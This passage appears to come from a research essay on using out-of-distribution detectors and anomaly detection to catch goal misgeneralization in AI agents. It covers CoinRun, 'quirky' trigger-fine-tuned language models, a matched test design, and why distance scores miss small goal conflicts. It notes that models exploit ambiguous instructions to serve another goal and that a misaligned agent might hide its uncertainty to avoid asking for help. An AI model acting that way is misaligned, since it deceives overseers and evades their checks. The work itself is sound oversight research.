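Plaut hypothesizes that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those in most OOD research. The CoinRun results also fit Li and colleagues' objection that a detector can use only the distinctions a model has learned to represent. The agent could earn its reward in training without tracking the coin, so it may represent a level with a moved coin the same way as an ordinary level. If the two representations are identical, no score computed from them can distinguish the levels.

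That is the extreme case, because training may not remove useless information from the network. In practice, the two representations will probably differ slightly, and the question is whether this difference is large compared with the normal variation between levels.

A detector that reads the raw input avoids losing information, but it has to find the relevant change among many irrelevant ones. A forum discussion, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, illustrates this with a factory robot. One participant proposes passing the robot's observations through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. The robot would shut down whenever the reconstruction was poor. If it opened an emergency exit, for example, the daylight and sky would be hard to reconstruct, and it would stop.

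Another participant replies that a new machine with its own AI might appear on the factory floor. This could change how the robot should behave, but the machine might look enough like the others for the autoencoder to reconstruct it well. The autoencoder might also compress the scene into a familiar representation that means something else.

In a similar experiment described by DeepMind (2022), an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert, which appeared as a red blob. The researchers then replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following it and losing points, even though it could observe the negative reward. A detector that checked images one at a time would probably have found little unusual, because each one still showed a red blob among spheres. The order of the visits and the negative reward were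 better signs of the shift.

The same difficulty limits a theoretical result by Plaut and his colleagues. They proved that an agent can eventually perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes that knowledge about one situation carries over to similar situations, and that the agent can compute similarity exactly. If similarity is measured by pixels, a moved coin violates the first assumption, because two almost identical images call for different actions. Plaut leaves open whether standard OOD detectors measure a suitable kind of similarity.

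### A small change among 4,096 directions

CoinRun may be weak evidence about language models, which represent far more than a small game-playing network does. A model that can discuss dentist appointments and calendars may well represent a conflict between them. The task-drift probes, for example, could distinguish an instruction from a mere mention of the same question. But a distance score can still miss information that a probe would find.

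Suppose, as an idealisation, that the hidden states of familiar texts have 4,096 dimensions and follow a Gaussian distribution. Whitening gives every direction a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and removes correlations between them. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the sum of 4,096 squared coordinates. Each squared coordinate has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √8,192, or about 90.5.

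Now suppose that a goal conflict shifts one direction by three standard deviations. The value *u* in that direction becomes *u* + 3, and its square becomes

(*u* + 3)² = *u*² + 6*u* + 9

Since *u* averages zero, the conflict adds 9 to the squared distance on average. This is only a tenth of the score's standard deviation, so the AUROC is 0.53. The table compares three ways of using the same hidden states, with thresholds that flag 1% of familiar texts.

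| Score | Conflicts caught |
|---|---|
| Squared distance over all 4,096 directions | 1.3% |
| Largest deviation in any one direction | About 5% |
| Value in the affected direction only | 75% |

The last score requires knowing which direction to check. A developer could learn this from labelled examples of the conflict, but not from the reference set alone. Checking each direction separately helps a little, but the threshold must be much stricter because each of the 4,096 directions could raise a false alarm. The second row also assumes that the conflict lies exactly along one of the directions being checked.

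A harmless change that affects many directions increases the distance far more. If a switch to Swahili shifted 500 directions by three standard deviations each, it would add 4,500 to the squared distance, which is about 50 times the squared distance's own standard deviation. The detector would flag nearly every Swahili request and almost none of the conflicts.

The calculation doesn't predict how real detectors will perform. A conflict that shifted 100 directions by the same amount would add 900, about ten standard deviations, and would be easy to detect. A shift of 15 standard deviations in a single direction would also let a detector catch more than half of the conflicts. Real hidden states also aren't perfectly Gaussian. MOOD's low recall on tool-call deception is consistent with the pessimistic case, but the guard's confident scores may also have cancelled large distances there.

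### Detecting "quirky" behaviour

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to find cases where a model produces its answers in an unusual way. The detector learns what the model's internal activity looks like on trusted examples and flags departures from it, without assuming a particular cause. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

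They fine-tuned the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The detectors learned only from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with 12 other names of each type, and the detectors had to give the Bob-like prompts higher scores. Because both groups had hard questions and new names, a detector could not succeed just by responding to those changes. An earlier version with only one name of each type was easier on nearly all the datasets, probably because detectors could use the name itself.

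The table below averages the paper's results over two groups of five datasets and over different detectors.

| Model | Arithmetic | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | AUROC 0.90 | AUROC 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC 0.92 | AUROC 0.50 |

No detector worked well on all the models and tasks. Even on the same questions about city populations, the average AUROC was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama. Llama's results were poor partly because, on three of the five non-arithmetic datasets, it had not learned to treat the two types of name differently, so there was little to detect. But it had learned to do so for city populations and for judging whether a text was positive or negative, and the average AUROCs there were still only 0.49 and 0.53.

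Trying more detectors on the same activations added little new information. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of another outlier score and at 0.99 with those of a method that counts previously unseen features. Estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer gave a more independent signal, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with the activations did not improve detection.

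Johnston and colleagues also separated the questions Alice and Bob would answer the same way from those they would answer differently. This comes close to testing for conflict separately from the cue that triggers the unusual behaviour.

| Model | Mahalanobis AUROC, same answer | Mahalanobis AUROC, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The detector did no better when the faulty rule changed the answer than when it didn't. It may have been responding to the type of name instead of the error. Or it may have correctly flagged cases where the model reached the right answer by the faulty method, as a mechanistic detector is supposed to do. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations.

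The researchers deliberately trained the quirky models to behave differently after a cue, whereas the CoinRun agent learned a proxy goal that its developers did not intend. Success on the quirky models would therefore not prove that a detector can find goal misgeneralization.

### Goal misgeneralization in language models

Plaut writes that, to his knowledge, researchers have demonstrated goal misgeneralization only in video games. That is too strong, because one of the papers he cites for this, by Shah and colleagues, includes the example of the language model Gopher asking an unnecessary question. However, Gopher learned to do this from its prompt, which is very different from a deployed model pursuing a harmful goal it learned in training. The example is consistent with Plaut's narrower statement that he knows of no systematic study in language models.

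He thinks the choice of reference set is a major obstacle to such a study, because an input that is new relative to the post-training data may be familiar from pretraining.

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested models that were given a goal and then an ambiguous user instruction that conflicted with it. Closed models and stronger open models could exploit the ambiguity to serve the original goal, and those that did so explicitly reasoned about the conflict. A monitor that read this reasoning might catch them. But the prompt supplied the goal, so the result doesn't show what goals models learn in training. A system can also pursue a proxy without writing or reasoning about a conflict, as the CoinRun agent did.

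Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, explain in general terms why training can leave a model's goal undetermined. Let *U* be the training objective, *Ũ* another objective, and *S* the set of training distributions. The training environment has goal-environment ambiguity if both objectives have the same best policies on every training distribution σ:

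argmax_π E_σ,π[*U*] = argmax_π E_σ,π[*Ũ*] for every σ in *S*

Friedl and colleagues prove that if *Ũ* leads to very poor results on *U* somewhere outside *S*, a training method that could produce any fully capable agent could produce one that pursues *Ũ* there. Real training methods may favour some goals over others, and the theorem doesn't show how often they favour the wrong one.

One of their examples could apply directly to language models. Suppose a model learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. The model could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. These goals differ only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to find. Such code may look much like the training data, so an ordinary OOD score could be low even though the two goals conflict there.

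The ambiguity also affects detectors, because the training data can't show which new features will separate the two goals. A developer needs information from elsewhere, such as a list of suspected proxies.

A model's training history also affects which proxy it learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents in one or two stages to reach objects of a particular colour and shape. They then offered 108 agents choices between pairs of objects, covering 276 pairs. The agents' choices were consistent enough that, after giving each object a single score based on some of an agent's choices, the researchers could predict which object it would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

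Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. So the same pair of objects may pose a conflict for one agent but not for another. A detector whose reference set included only second-stage data would have no record of what the agent learned to value in the first. Language models also go through several stages of training, but the experiment doesn't show whether their goals persist in the same way.

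### Would a misaligned agent ask for help?

An agent with the wrong goal might have a reason to hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. Plaut accepts that this is probably true, but he intends his approach to be part of training, not a way to catch a misaligned agent after deployment. The aim is to train an agent that is uncertain about its true objective and therefore has an incentive to ask for help.

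This answers the objection only if the training succeeds. The ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues describe could also affect the goal of asking for help. An agent might learn to ask only in the kinds of situation where training rewarded it for asking.

In the CoinRun experiments, separate software decided when the agent would ask for help by comparing a score with a threshold, so the agent could not deliberately conceal its uncertainty. A company can set up an OOD detector for a language model in the same way. The CoinRun method was weak because its scores did not respond to the moved coin at the right time, and an honest agent with the same representation would have had the same problem.

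Plaut also describes an experiment in which language models themselves decided whether to quit a task. He and his colleagues told 12 models that they could quit and specified when they had to, such as when they could not rule out negative consequences. A language model scored the results across 144 simulated tasks with tools. Average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. Plaut notes that the experiment did not test a safety instruction without the option to quit, so the improvement may come partly from mentioning safety. The experiment also did not test whether models would quit when a proxy and the intended goal conflict without any obvious danger.

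### A proposed matched test

To test whether a detector responds to goal conflict, researchers would have to vary the conflict separately from superficial details of the input. *Propensity Inference* (2026) offers a precedent, though it measured behaviour instead of OOD scores. It tested how 12 factors affected 23 language models. These factors included conflict between goals, as well as superficial details such as the date and the amount of filler text.

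The scheduling assistant could provide a simple version of the test. In every training example, people who mention an appointment have also blocked it out in their calendar. The researchers would write test cases in which an attendee mentions a dentist appointment, then make two small edits to each:

- **Conflict edit:** delete the dentist appointment from the calendar but leave it in the message. The first empty slot is now a time when she can't attend.
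- **Harmless edit:** delete a cancelled lunch of the same length. The newly empty slot is a time when she really can attend.

Both edits remove one calendar entry, so a detector that responds only to the conflict edit is unlikely to be reacting to the deletion alone. Each version would appear in both English and Swahili. The invented scores below show why all four combinations are needed.

| Language | Harmless edit | Conflict edit |
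|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 11 |
| Swahili | 30 | 31 |

Comparing ordinary English requests with Swahili conflicts would give a difference of 21 points, of which the language accounts for 20 and the conflict for only one. Someone who saw only the total could mistake it for evidence that the detector works.

The full procedure would be:

1. Train the assistant on data where the goal and the proxy always agree, and use that data as the reference set. Set aside some familiar examples for the threshold.
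2. Run the assistant on the conflict cases and record which slots it books. If it reads the message and avoids the dentist appointment, it has not learned the proxy, and there is no goal misgeneralization to detect.
3. Score all four versions of each case, without using any conflict cases to choose the layer, formula or threshold.
4. Compare the two edits within each language, both as matched pairs and with the fixed threshold.
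5. Record whether the alarm comes before the assistant sends the invitation.
6. Compare the detector with random requests at the same rate. A probe trained on other conflict cases would show how much information the hidden states contain.

The fourth step needs both comparisons because they can give opposite impressions. In the idealised calculation, the conflict changes the squared distance by 6*u* + 9. If the two versions of a case were otherwise identical, the conflict version would score higher in 93% of pairs, because the rest of the text cancels out. Yet the same score would catch only 1.3% of conflicts at a 1% false positive rate. The matched comparison tests whether the detector responds to the conflict at all, while the threshold tests whether the response is large enough to raise an alarm in actual use, where there is no matched version to compare with.

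The researchers should repeat the test with other proxies, such as always accepting the manager's preferred time, because a detector that finds missing appointments may have learned something specific to calendars. They should also finalize the detector before they write the new cases, because a developer who already knows the proxy could add examples of the conflict to the assistant's training data.
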